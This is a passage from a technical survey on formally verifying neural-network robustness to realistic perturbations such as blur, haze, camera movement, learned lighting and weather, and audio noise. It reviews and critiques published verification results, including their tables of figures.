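At strength z, the picture is a mixture of the sharp image, with weight 1 − z, and the fully blurred one, with weight z. A shorter camera movement produces a different picture. With a horizontal kernel of size 9, full strength spreads the vertical line over nine pixels of 0.11 each. At z = 1/3, the line itself has a value of 0.70, and its eight neighbours in the row have 0.04 each. A uniform movement a third as long would spread the line over three pixels of 0.33 each. No value of z produces that picture, so a proof for every strength from 0 to 1 does not cover the shorter movement.

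The mixture describes one real event, in which the camera rests at the midpoint of its path for two thirds of the exposure and moves along the whole path in the remaining third. This is not what engineers usually mean by mild camera shake.

On ResNet18, for box blur with strengths up to 0.6, the verifier proved 35 of 50 images with a kernel of size 5 and 37 with size 9. The wider blur, which should be harder to cope with, did not lower the count because the mixture always keeps at least 40% of the sharp image, and the wide kernel makes the blurred part so smooth that it mostly just lowers the contrast.

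Brückner and Lomuscio's own theorem allows a better model. Suppose the camera moves uniformly by L pixels, and each kernel weight is the share of the path that falls on that pixel. For L between 3 and 5, the three middle weights are 1/L and the two outer ones are (L − 3)/(2L). Every such kernel is a weighted average of the kernels of size 3 and size 5, with weight 5(L − 3)/(2L) on the larger one. An engineer can therefore interpolate from the identity kernel to the size-3 kernel, then from size 3 to size 5, and so on. Four queries, each with one parameter, would cover every uniform horizontal movement of up to nine pixels.

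Brückner and Lomuscio tested four angles, and covering every direction would take more work. *Estimation of motion blur kernel parameters using regression convolutional neural networks* (2023) describes straight movements by length and angle, and estimates that a classifier would need 13,034 classes to distinguish 99 lengths and 180 angles. Even that many classes would cover only straight movements, and a real hand doesn't move in a straight line.

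### Haze, and why some changes were only tested

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model uniform haze as

T(x; ε)ᵢ = (1 − ε)xᵢ + εC,

where C is the colour of the haze and ε stands for its density. The first term is the light that still arrives from the scene, and the second is the glow that the droplets add. For a grey-scale image, this is the contrast formula from the runway experiments with μ = C and θ = 1 − ε, so a proof for reduced contrast around the right grey level is also a proof for haze. Real haze thickens with distance. One value of ε is therefore reasonable for a traffic sign, which is all about equally far from the camera, but much less so for a runway that stretches away for two kilometres.

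The formula is linear in ε, so Paterson and colleagues could encode it in the verifier Marabou. For contrast and blur, they tested individual values of ε. Their contrast function is (xᵢ − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1, and the division makes it nonlinear in ε. Substituting c = 1/(1 − ε) turns the function into 0.5 + c(xᵢ − 0.5), which is linear in c, and a verifier can handle the cut-off with ReLUs. Blur is harder to encode. They use Gaussian kernels, whose weights follow a bell curve, and ε sets the curve's standard deviation. The weights vary nonlinearly with ε in different ways, so no single substitution makes them all linear. A verifier would have to enclose the weights or the blurred pixels between linear bounds, as it does for gamma correction.

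In one experiment, Paterson and colleagues used two small networks that read speed-limit signs and looked for the lowest density of haze that causes an error. On all 30 images they tried, verification gave the same threshold as testing, so the proof confirmed the number without changing it. They also compared the thresholds with those for the pixel ball:

| Image | Ball, network 1A | Ball, network 1B | Haze, network 1A | Haze, network 1B |
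|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |

On images 4 and 52, network 1B looks more robust when measured by the ball and less robust when measured by haze. But the networks' ball thresholds on these images differ by only a step or two of the search, which is too coarse to rank them with much confidence. Image 114 is better evidence that the two measures can disagree, because the networks have the same ball threshold but one tolerates twice as much haze.

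In tests of larger networks on the same signs, the best network depended on the amount of haze. The network that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, did worse than a similar one once ε passed about 0.7. At ε = 1 every image is the same solid colour, which both networks assign to one particular class, so signs of that class appear almost unaffected by haze.

### A network that imitates the blur

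Another way to handle nonlinear blur is to train a small network to compute it. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) did this in *veriFIRE* for an airborne system that looks for wildfires in infrared images. A new fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its light over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a function that computes this patch, and laboratory measurements had confirmed its accuracy.

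Two of the function's three inputs give the fire's position within the central pixel, and the third gives the spread, which varies slightly between sensors because of production tolerances. Refaeli and colleagues added the fire's intensity as a fourth input. They trained a network with about 18,500 parameters to reproduce the patch, inserted its output into a recorded background, and passed the result to the detector, which has about 92,000 parameters. The detector's score had to stay above the alarm threshold for every combination of the four inputs within their ranges.

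The results cover 2,011 queries, although the description of the setup mentions 1,698. Even with only four parameters varying rather than a thousand pixels, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 1,251 queries after four hours each. It proved 548 and found counterexamples for 212. Proofs took more than two hours on average, and counterexamples took 44 seconds. When only the intensity varied and the score had to stay at or above its starting value, the verifier settled all 2,011 queries in about five minutes or less.

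The proofs apply only to the imitation of the manufacturer's function. Refaeli and colleagues checked on separate samples that the imitation's error stays below the sensor's noise floor, and they consider it negligible. But this check does not bound the error between samples, and even a small error could matter where the score only just clears the threshold. Still, the range for the spread comes from how the sensors are made, so it has a much firmer basis than a strength from 0 to 1.

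### Moving the camera

Camera movement during an exposure causes blur, and movement between exposures changes the viewpoint. The metaroom benchmark in the 2026 competition used tiny camera movements. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) attempts verification over ranges thousands of times larger.

They consider flat scenes, such as a road sign or a runway. Two views of a plane are related by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that maps each point in one picture to a point in the other:

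H = M(R − t·nᵀ/d)M⁻¹.

Here M contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R is the rotation, t the translation, n the direction perpendicular to the plane, and d the distance to it. If the camera only rotates, t is zero and the formula holds for any scene, flat or not.

When the camera turns sideways (yaw) by an angle ψ, the pixel at the centre of the new image comes from a point f·tan ψ pixels from the centre of the old one, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a one-degree turn moves the centre by 17 pixels and a point 500 pixels to one side by 22. Shifting the whole image uniformly would not reproduce this difference, which is due to perspective.

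The proof then takes four steps:

1. For each pixel of the new picture, the inverse homography gives its source in the original. The source usually lies between pixels, so the method interpolates between the neighbouring values. The pixel's value becomes a curve that depends on the camera movement.
2. The method samples this curve and fits straight segments above and below it. The curve may still cross them between samples.
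3. A limit L on how fast the error can change closes this gap. Between two samples a distance w apart, the error cannot exceed their average by more than Lw/2. The method splits the range until it knows the largest possible crossing to within a small tolerance, then moves the segments outwards by that amount.
4. The verifier Venus receives the segments as bounds on the pixels and checks the network.

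The final bounds are sound, but each pixel can vary within a narrow band around its curve. As in metaroom, a counterexample may therefore not match any real camera position.

Durand and colleagues tried the method on 100 images from each of three collections used in the competition. For yaw of up to 5°, they verified 25% of the digits, 7% of the CIFAR-10 images and none of the traffic signs. For roll, which rotates the picture, the shares were 61%, 69% and 0%. The angles are hard to interpret on their own because a scanned digit has no camera position, so the researchers had to choose a focal length that made the movements look reasonable. The pixels that enter from outside the frame also affect the result. For yaw of up to 2.5°, they verified 34% of the CIFAR-10 images with black borders and 42% with a mirrored continuation of the image.

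They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of its test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. The first figure is surprisingly low, because with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways movement of 10 centimetres shifts an object a kilometre away by only a tenth of a pixel in the image. Either the classifier is extremely sensitive or the bounds are too loose to show that it isn't, and we can't tell which from the share of certified images.

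### Roll and contrast during landing

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) studies a longer chain, in which a detector, YOLOv8-Pose, finds the four corners of a runway and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. The perturbations are contrast changes and roll, as when an aircraft banks. Roll does not move the aircraft, so the calculated position should stay the same. The system fails if the position is wrong by more than 1,000 metres, a very lenient limit given that some images were taken from less than 2,600 metres away.

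Theau and Ducoffe look for failures with GeoRobust, a search tool that divides the parameter range into rectangles, runs the system at points within them, and keeps dividing the rectangles that could contain the worst case. On 100 images with roll of up to 10° and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.4, the search pushed the median error past 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. A standard gradient-based attack stalled at about 500 metres and did worse than random sampling. For images from the closest quarter of the approaches, roll of about 15° was enough to make at least 90% fail. Some failures may be missed detections, because they assign an error of 5,000 metres when the detector finds no runway. A missing position is probably less dangerous than a wrong one, since the rest of the system can detect that there is no position.

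The failures are real counterexamples within this model of roll and contrast. Theau and Ducoffe also report that GeoRobust discards over 80% of the range as safe within ten rounds, but a verifier would still have to check the discarded regions, because the underlying algorithm, DIRECT, only postpones the less promising rectangles and may return to them in later rounds. Their argument that the search eventually finds the worst case also assumes that the error changes gradually with the parameters, but the error jumps to 5,000 metres when the detector loses the runway. The experiments also don't rule out failures in what they call a "guaranteed robustness zone", the roll angles up to the experimental limit of 45° at which the attacks found no failures.

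## Perturbations learned from data

Brightness, blur and uniform haze have short formulas, but snow does not. Flakes near the lens leave large blurred streaks, distant ones form a pale veil, and snow on the ground hides lane markings. Darkening a daytime image does not reproduce night, because headlights and street lamps replace the sun and cast shadows in new directions. As with the moving lamp mentioned earlier, the result depends on the shapes and materials in the scene. A graphics program can calculate these effects from a three-dimensional model, but a photograph does not include one. Researchers have therefore trained networks on examples to imitate the changes.

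### A network as the perturbation function

A generative model is a network that produces images similar to those it was trained on. Its decoder G(x, z) takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, the latent variables, and returns a changed image. The latent variables serve as θ. Nobody assigns them meanings in advance, so one may turn out to move the shadows and another to warm the colours.

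Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train the decoder on pairs of images that show the same scene with and without the change. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The encoder sees both images and returns a normal distribution over z.
- The decoder receives the clean image and a value of z drawn from that distribution, and tries to reproduce the changed image.
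- The prior network sees only the clean image and predicts which values of z are likely.

Training reduces the decoder's squared error plus a penalty for any difference between the distributions from the encoder and the prior network. Without the penalty, the encoder could scatter the changed images all over the latent space, and no small ball would contain them. After training, engineers can discard the encoder. If the prior network returns a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), the perturbation function is

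T(x; u) = G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·u),

with one entry of u for each latent variable. A worst-case requirement covers every u in a ball of radius ε. For a probabilistic requirement, u follows a standard normal distribution, cut off at that radius.

At u = 0, the function returns a typical changed image, not the clean one. If all the training pairs show snow, the ball is centred on average snow and may not contain the clean image.

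Wong and Kolter want a learned set to contain a close approximation of every real changed image and to give such images a high probability. They prove that successful training leads to both properties. For the first, they start with a ball that contains half of the normal distribution. For a given pair of original and changed images, a larger ball then contains a z whose decoded image has at most twice the average squared error that the decoder made on that pair during training. The radius may have to be much larger, because the increase depends on how much the outputs of the encoder and the prior network still differ. For their lighting model, the reported difference adds more than 11 to the radius for an average pair. The theorem also applies to one pair at a time, so it gives no guarantee for a snowfall that isn't in the data.

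### Lighting learned from photographs

Wong and Kolter's most realistic experiment uses a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task is to label every part of a picture with its material. They trained the labelling network in four ways, then searched the learned set for the lighting that caused the most errors. The table shows percentage accuracy on test scenes.

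| Training images | Real lighting changes | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 8.81 | Attack, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting angle | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| Photographs under varied lighting | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random generated lighting | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Worst generated lighting found | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Training on the worst generated lighting raises accuracy under the strongest attack by about 8 points but lowers accuracy on real lighting changes by 3.5 points. The network in the last row has an advantage under this attack because it was trained with the same generator that the attack uses. Random generated lighting was less useful for training than real photographs in every column, so the generator probably misses some of the real variation.

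On CIFAR-10 with 12 artificial corruptions, such as fog and blur, training on generated images gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for training on the corrupted images themselves. The paper overstates one result on this dataset by comparing one network's 66% accuracy at radius 3.9 with another's 17.8% at radius 10.2. At radius 3.9, the second network reaches 37.2%.

All these figures come from tests and attacks. Wong and Kolter also report certified results, which they obtain by random sampling.

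### Joining the generator to the classifier

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) aim to prove the worst-case requirement without sampling. They connect the decoder's output to the classifier's input, so the decoder acts like a prepended layer, although it is itself a network. They hold the clean image fixed, which leaves the latent variables as the only inputs.

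The decoder's last step is the obstacle to verification. Most image generators end with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which turns any number v into a pixel value between 0 and 1. A sigmoid is curved, so a verifier cannot treat it exactly by splitting it into straight pieces, as it can with a ReLU. The joined network has one sigmoid for every pixel value, 784 for a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

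As with gamma correction, a verifier can enclose each curve between two straight lines. For example, if v lies between 0 and 4, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and the straight line between those endpoints is a lower bound. At v = 2, the line gives 0.74, but the sigmoid gives 0.88. The verifier may then report a counterexample in which v is 2 and this pixel is 0.75, a combination the generator could not produce.

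Wu and colleagues remove such false counterexamples as they appear:

1. They enclose every sigmoid between two lines.
2. The verifier Marabou tries to prove the requirement. A proof also holds for the exact network, because the lines enclose the true curve.
3. If Marabou finds a counterexample, they compare its pixel values with the exact sigmoids. If all of them match, the counterexample is real and the search ends.
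4. Otherwise they add a bound with a bend in it. In the example, the new lower bound runs from 0.5 at v = 0 to 0.88 at v = 2 and on to 0.98 at v = 4, which excludes the false value of 0.75. Marabou then tries again.

They add at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round. Giving every sigmoid extra bounds from the start worked less well, because the verifier then had too many cases to consider. Over ten combinations of generator and classifier, refinement increased the average provable radius by a modest 4% to 13% compared with Marabou on the unrefined enclosure, and the average running times were 2 to 18 times as long.

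The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images they could prove safe within 20 minutes each.

| Perturbation | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such figures to find the changes a network handles badly. That is risky because each perturbation has its own generator, and σ(x) rescales the radius differently for each generator and image. A radius of 0.2 might mean a faint brightening in one row and a strong slant in another.

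The radii are also small compared with the distribution that the generator learned. If each latent variable is limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, the range contains 38% of random draws when only one variable affects the image, but about 0.05% when all eight of the generators' variables do.

Despite the paper's title, none of these perturbations came from the real world. Wu and colleagues generated the training pairs with formulas, so the experiments test the proof method but not how well a generator captures real fog. The dist_shift benchmark in the 2026 competition, which uses slanted digits, is the same kind of problem.

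In a comparison of training methods on slanted digits, two networks had almost the same accuracy on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but their certified shares at radius 0.1 were 37.0% and 73.8% respectively. A third network, trained with the slant generator, reached 96.5% accuracy and a certified share of 86.6%. Accuracy on random samples can therefore be a poor guide to what a verifier can prove.

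### An aircraft on a runway

A generator can also produce the whole image instead of altering a given one. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a network that steers a taxiing Cessna using images from a camera on its wing. The generator has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two latent variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. A proof can then cover every position on the runway, not just those in a set of test images.

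Katz and colleagues took 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator along 200 metres of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how they simplified the problem to make verification feasible. They reduced the pictures from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey. Their original generator was part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), where it learned by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones. They then trained a smaller network, made only of ordinary ReLU layers, to copy the generator's output.

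The proof concerns the aircraft's whole path:

1. They divide the possible positions and headings into small cells.
2. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle that the controller could choose, over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables.
3. The equations of motion give all the cells that the aircraft could reach one time step later. At 3 metres from the centreline and no heading error, for example, the steering rule sets an angle of 2.2 degrees, which turns the aircraft back by about 2.2 degrees per second.
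4. A cell is safe if the aircraft cannot leave the runway from it, either in the next step or through any later chain of cells.

Katz and colleagues report guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway and comes close to the centreline within a few seconds, whatever images the generator produces. This is much more useful than showing that individual images are classified correctly. The proof is conservative in one respect, because the latent variables can take new values at every step, so it covers sequences in which the view changes more abruptly than it would in reality.

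The guarantee does not cover weather or time of day. The two latent variables represent differences along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The preprocessing also gives every picture an average pixel value of 0.5, which removes most uniform changes in brightness before the picture reaches the controller.

Competition benchmarks with generators cover only a single step of such a problem. A taxiing query written like the benchmark with a vehicle ahead would set ranges for the four inputs of one cell and forbid any output outside fixed limits. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the older specification format could not express linear constraints. An engineer could not simply require the estimated position to be within a metre of the true position, which is itself a variable. The 2026 format removes this restriction, but showing that the aircraft stays on the runway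 still requires many queries and the equations of motion.

### Driving and emergency braking

The latent variables in the taxiing study do not represent brightness. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to include brightness when verifying two networks that steer a simulated car. Their method, SEVIN, trains an autoencoder with eight latent variables on road images, both as recorded and with the brightness changed to between 80% and 120% of the original. It then samples the latent values of images that call for a certain steering action, such as a right turn, and finds the smallest convex region containing the sample. The verifier α,β-CROWN checks whether the controller steers correctly for every image the decoder produces from that region.

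Two of the five requirements concerned the direction of steering, and three set narrower ranges of steering values. At 80–120% brightness, the controller based on ResNet18 met all five, but the other controller, NvidiaNet, failed to keep its steering between 0.1 and 0.4 when required. At 50–150%, ResNet18 failed the same requirement and one of the two on direction. Under vertical motion blur with kernels of up to 6 pixels, ResNet18 met every requirement, although the paper's discussion says that it failed at the highest level of both perturbations. Most proofs took less than a second.

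The 80–120% brightness range describes the training images, and the verifier does not control brightness as an input. SEVIN therefore does not prove that a given picture gets the same answer at every brightness in that range. Prepending a layer with a single brightness multiplier could allow that proof, but SEVIN has the advantage of covering many road scenes in one query.

It is unclear how many scenes the region covers. The method keeps only latent values within two standard deviations of the region's mean. That would include 95% of a normal distribution in one dimension, but only 14% in eight dimensions with equal spread. The region may also contain images that do not belong there. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the average of two latent values for right turns also decodes to a right turn, but this is not guaranteed.

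Newer work aims for more faithful generators. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) returns to the taxiing problem and adds emergency braking, which it describes as an open problem. One of its baselines, from 2025, checks every state in a 100 × 100 grid of starting cells against every image the generator can produce. That baseline also includes a colour generator. The 2026 paper judges realism by giving the perception network frames from each source and comparing the positions or distances the network estimates.

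### Images that the generator cannot produce

All these proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, which is a serious limitation. If the taxiing generator never produces images of wet tarmac, the proof does not apply in the rain. A poor generator also makes the proof easier, because a smaller set of images contains fewer counterexamples. Katz and colleagues saw signs of this problem in one of their simplified generators, which had mode collapse, meaning that its images varied too little.

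Wu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but reply that people can inspect each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, then improve whichever one failed. However, successful verification produces no counterexample to inspect, so this method cannot reveal types of image that are missing from the generator's output.

#### Measuring the reconstruction error

Engineers can check how closely the generator reproduces real images that were not used in training. Wong and Kolter report an average error of 0.006 for their lighting model on test scenes and call this accurate. If the error is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is wrong by about 0.08.

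A low average error can hide the loss of an important detail. If the taxiing generator omits a centreline dash that makes 2 of the 128 pixels brighter by 0.5, the mean squared error is only 0.004, but the controller may steer by that dash. Katz and colleagues measure the distance from each real picture to the nearest one the generator can produce, and they look at the whole distribution of distances instead of one average. However, they define this measure on the training images, so a generator that had memorised them would score perfectly.

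Held-out images also tend to come from the same collection as the training images. Testing on new scenes under the same 25 lighting conditions shows whether the model can handle new rooms, but not a new kind of lamp.

#### Adding a pixel ball

A more rigorous response is to require the correct answer for every image that differs from a generated one by at most r at each pixel, as in the joint queries about brightness and noise. The proof then covers any real image that close to a generated one.

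The radius r must cover the largest pixel error in an image, which is at least as large as the typical one, so a typical error of 0.08 needs a radius of at least 0.08. For the Airbus runway classifier, a radius of 0.05 was already too large for most proofs. The ball also brings back thousands of independent inputs, which the generator was supposed to avoid. Adding the ball is practical only when the generator is very accurate, as in the wildfire study.

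#### Comparing outputs instead of pixels

The network under test may ignore most of the pixel errors, so it makes sense to measure their effect on its output. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the steering only slightly, and they aim for about 1%. Their requirement for a left turn allows any steering value up to zero. To use the assumption in a proof, they would need to leave room for the error, for example by requiring the steering to stay at least that far below zero.

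The comparison in *Stochastic World Models* also uses the network's output, on held-out frames. For each true state, it shows the median and the middle half of the network's estimates. Two generators can produce the same median and middle half but still differ in the rare images that make the network fail.

#### Using a deterministic generator

A decoder is deterministic, so the same inputs, including z, always give the same image. This makes the requirement precise and lets anyone reproduce a counterexample, but it does not enlarge the set of images the requirement covers. Removing the latent variables would leave the taxiing generator with one image for each position and heading. The verifier would then have only two inputs, but the proof would no longer cover a missing centreline dash, let alone rain.

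## Noise and other changes in sound

Sound is easier to model than snow or nightfall in one respect, because pressure waves add. When a lorry passes during a conversation, the microphone picks up the sum of the speech and the lorry. An engineer can record the lorry separately and mix it into clean speech, without training a generator. The next step is harder to model, because most speech networks receive features computed from the recording, and that computation is not linear.

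### From the waveform to the network

A digital recording is a list of samples, typically 16,000 for each second of speech, with values between −1 and 1. A front end converts this waveform into features. The settings below come from *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026).

1. The front end cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and fades out the edges of each frame.
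2. A Fourier transform splits each frame into frequencies. It returns a complex number for each one, whose magnitude is the strength of that frequency.
3. The front end squares the magnitudes, which gives the power, and adds up the power within 64 overlapping bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by separating low pitches more finely than high ones.
4. It takes the logarithm of the power in each band.

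A log-mel spectrogram represents one second of speech as about a hundred columns of 64 numbers. It resembles a picture with time on the horizontal axis and pitch on the vertical axis.

### Perturbation functions for sound

Let xₜ be the sample at time t. The usual models are:

- Gain: T(x; g)ₜ = g·xₜ
- Additive noise: T(x; α)ₜ = xₜ + α·nₜ, where n is a noise signal and α its strength
- Reverberation: T(x; h)ₜ = h₀xₜ + h₁xₜ₋₁ + h₂xₜ₋₂ + …
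- Band limiting: the same sum as for reverberation, with weights that remove the frequencies outside a band, as a telephone line does

Reverberation is a convolution, like blur, but over time. The weights h are the room's impulse response, which is what a microphone would pick up after a single sharp click. They begin with the direct sound and continue with the echoes. Engineers summarise a room by its reverberation time, the time the echoes take to fade by 60 decibels. An echo that lasts half a second needs 8,000 weights at 16,000 samples a second.

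The noise n can be white, with equal power at all frequencies, or coloured, with more power at some frequencies than at others. It can also be a recording of a real place. Engineers set its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels:

SNR = 20·log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖αn‖₂).

For example, if the speech has a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.1 and the signal-to-noise ratio should be 20 dB, which is an amplitude ratio of 10, the noise needs an RMS level of 0.01. If the recording of the lorry has an RMS level of 0.05, then α = 0.2. At 40 dB the noise level would be 0.001, and at 10 dB about 0.032. The ratio is an average over the whole recording, so if half of the clip is silent, the ratio during the speech is 23 dB.

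Recognisers now cope much better with such noise. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021), white noise at roughly 10–14 dB raised the word error rate of DeepSpeech2, a standard recogniser at the time, from 9.7% to 27%. The word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words, divided by the number of words in the correct transcription. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) finds that Gaussian noise at 10 dB has little effect on the overall error rate of the recognisers it tests, though strong reverberation still raises it for some of them.

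White noise is a milder test than restaurant noise. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) contains 114 perturbations, including recorded noise from four collections at 10 to 40 dB, real and simulated room responses, gain, and filters that remove high or low frequencies. It applies each one separately to clean speech, so a developer can tell which change causes the errors. Larger recognisers tended to be more robust than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were trained on much more data. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) adds background music, crowds, traffic and people talking over each other. Overlapping speech doesn't fit the formula for additive noise very well, because the "noise" also consists of words that a recogniser might correctly transcribe.

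### Small changes that become large

A change in gain multiplies the waveform by a factor g. This multiplies every power by g², which adds 2·ln g to every log-power feature. The spectrogram gets uniformly brighter or darker, so a verifier can treat the change exactly like a brightness shift in an image. Many systems also rescale each recording to a fixed loudness, which removes the change.

Additive noise behaves differently. If the speech has the complex value X at some frequency and the noise has the value N, the power of the mixture is

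|X + αN|² = |X|² + 2α·Re(X·N̄) + α²|N|²,

where N̄ is the complex conjugate of N. The middle term is positive when the two waves are in step and negative when they are out of step. The logarithm then magnifies changes in quiet bands. If noise adds a power of 0.01 to a band that had a power of 1, the feature rises by 0.01. In a band that had a power of 0.0001, it rises by 4.6. Faint noise therefore leaves the vowels almost unchanged but fills in the pauses and the weak consonants.

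### Bounding the square and the logarithm

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) carries linear bounds through the whole front end. Fading the edges of a frame and taking its Fourier transform are both linear, so the paper's verifier, PROVER, combines them in one matrix, with the real and imaginary parts kept separate. Adding up the power in each band is also linear, so only the square and the logarithm need approximate bounds.

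As with gamma correction, PROVER bounds the curve v² from above by the line through its endpoints and from below by a tangent, in this case the one parallel to that line. For v between 1 and 3, this gives 4v − 4 ≤ v² ≤ 4v − 3. The logarithm curves the other way, so the line through its endpoints is the lower bound and the tangent is the upper bound.

The two steps can conflict. Between 1 and 5, the parallel tangent to v² is 6v − 9, which equals −3 at v = 1, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. PROVER then switches to a flatter tangent, close to 4v − 4, which stays just above zero. When the range of v includes zero, the lower bound is zero. If this happens at every frequency in a band, as it can in silence, the logarithm has no lower limit unless the front end adds a small constant first.

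Tracking the connections between samples made a large difference. On spoken digits, a simpler version of PROVER proved 86% of recordings safe at a very small perturbation and 70% at one about three times as large. With plain intervals for the square and the logarithm, these shares fell to 61% and 20%.

### Proofs for single words

Ryou and colleagues verified LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read the features frame by frame and carry a memory from one frame to the next. Each unit multiplies the outputs of two curved functions, σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid. A verifier has to enclose this curved surface between two planes. To find the lower plane, PROVER samples 100 points on the surface and uses linear programming to find the closest plane below all of them. It then computes exactly how far the surface dips below that plane elsewhere and lowers the plane by that amount.

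The closest plane for each unit is not always the best for the proof as a whole. A refined version finds five valid planes for each bound and searches for the weighted average that gives the best bound on the margin. Any weighted average of valid bounds is also valid. In the paper's small worked example, this raises the lower bound on the margin from −0.11 to 0.01, which completes the proof.

Like the pixel ball, the requirement allows every sample to change independently by up to ε. Ryou and colleagues give ε in decibels relative to the loudest sample, so at −80 dB each sample may change by at most a ten-thousandth of the peak. They tested the first 100 correctly classified recordings at each setting. The digit network classified 83.6% of its test recordings correctly. At −70 dB, the refined version of the method proved twice as many recordings safe as the simpler one. For a second network,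 which distinguishes 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy, the refined version proved 75% of the tested recordings safe at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

The proofs for the 35 words cover only changes smaller than one step of a recording with 16 bits per sample. Each step is 1/32,768 of the largest possible value, or about −90 dB, and no audible noise is that faint. The results show that proofs can include the front end, but they give no reason to trust the network in a noisy room.

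Longer recordings are likely to make this worse, because the bounds loosen at every frame. Ryou and colleagues measured the effect on images of digits, which they cut into strips and fed to an LSTM one at a time. PROVER proved 91% of the images safe with four strips, but only 63% with seven. The spoken digits averaged about 15 frames. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) looks for a property of the memory that holds at all time steps, so that a verifier can check a single ordinary network instead of following every frame. The speaker-recognition networks in its 2,850 queries had only about 220 neurons each, and the limit of 0.01 on each input was "selected arbitrarily."

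### Guarantees from added noise

A smoothed classifier does not need these bounds. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the recording and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, it provably stays the same for every disturbance δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R, except for a small chance that random sampling error makes the guarantee wrong. The method works with networks of any size or type.

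Park and colleagues applied this to short spoken commands and to environmental sounds such as those in the ESC-50 collection, using 10,000 noisy copies for each certificate. An example counts as certified if the smoothed classifier classifies it correctly and R is above zero. The last column gives the SNR of a disturbance of size R, so lower values are better.

| Sounds | σ of the added noise | Certified | Median R | R as an SNR |
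|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, 1 second | 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.0080 | 84.0 dB |
| Commands, 1 second | 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.0640 | 65.9 dB |
| Environmental, 5 seconds | 0.0025 | 68.70% | 0.0080 | 91.0 dB |
| Environmental, 5 seconds | 0.02 | 65.53% | 0.0640 | 72.9 dB |

Both collections have the same median radius at each noise level because that radius is the largest that 10,000 copies can establish. For a typical recording, all the copies must have received the same answer, and more copies would have given a larger radius. Park and colleagues attribute the different SNRs to different waveform energies. They scale every recording to the same RMS level, so a fixed radius is a smaller disturbance, relative to the sound, in a longer recording. The whole 7 dB difference comes from one collection's clips being five times as long as the other's.

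Everyday noise, at 10 to 40 dB, is far outside all of these radii. But the certificates also include a result for random white noise at 34 dB (σ = 0.02), which is closer to everyday conditions. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, the probability of a different answer under this noise is below 0.07%, with 99.9% confidence. An engineer worried about microphone hiss would find this more useful than the worst-case guarantee at 66 dB.

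Park and colleagues mainly warn that a certificate applies only where the noise was added. Adding the noise to the log-mel features instead of the waveform raised the certified share of environmental sounds from 65.53% to 68.42%, but this does not mean greater robustness to sound, because a ball of feature values does not correspond to any ball of waveforms. They also found that clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 lowered the certified share of commands from 92.25% to 80.05%. Their reported SNRs imply an RMS level of 1, so the clipping must also have cut off the loud parts of the clean recordings, and the drop therefore reflects the clipping more than the noise.

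#### Recognising speakers

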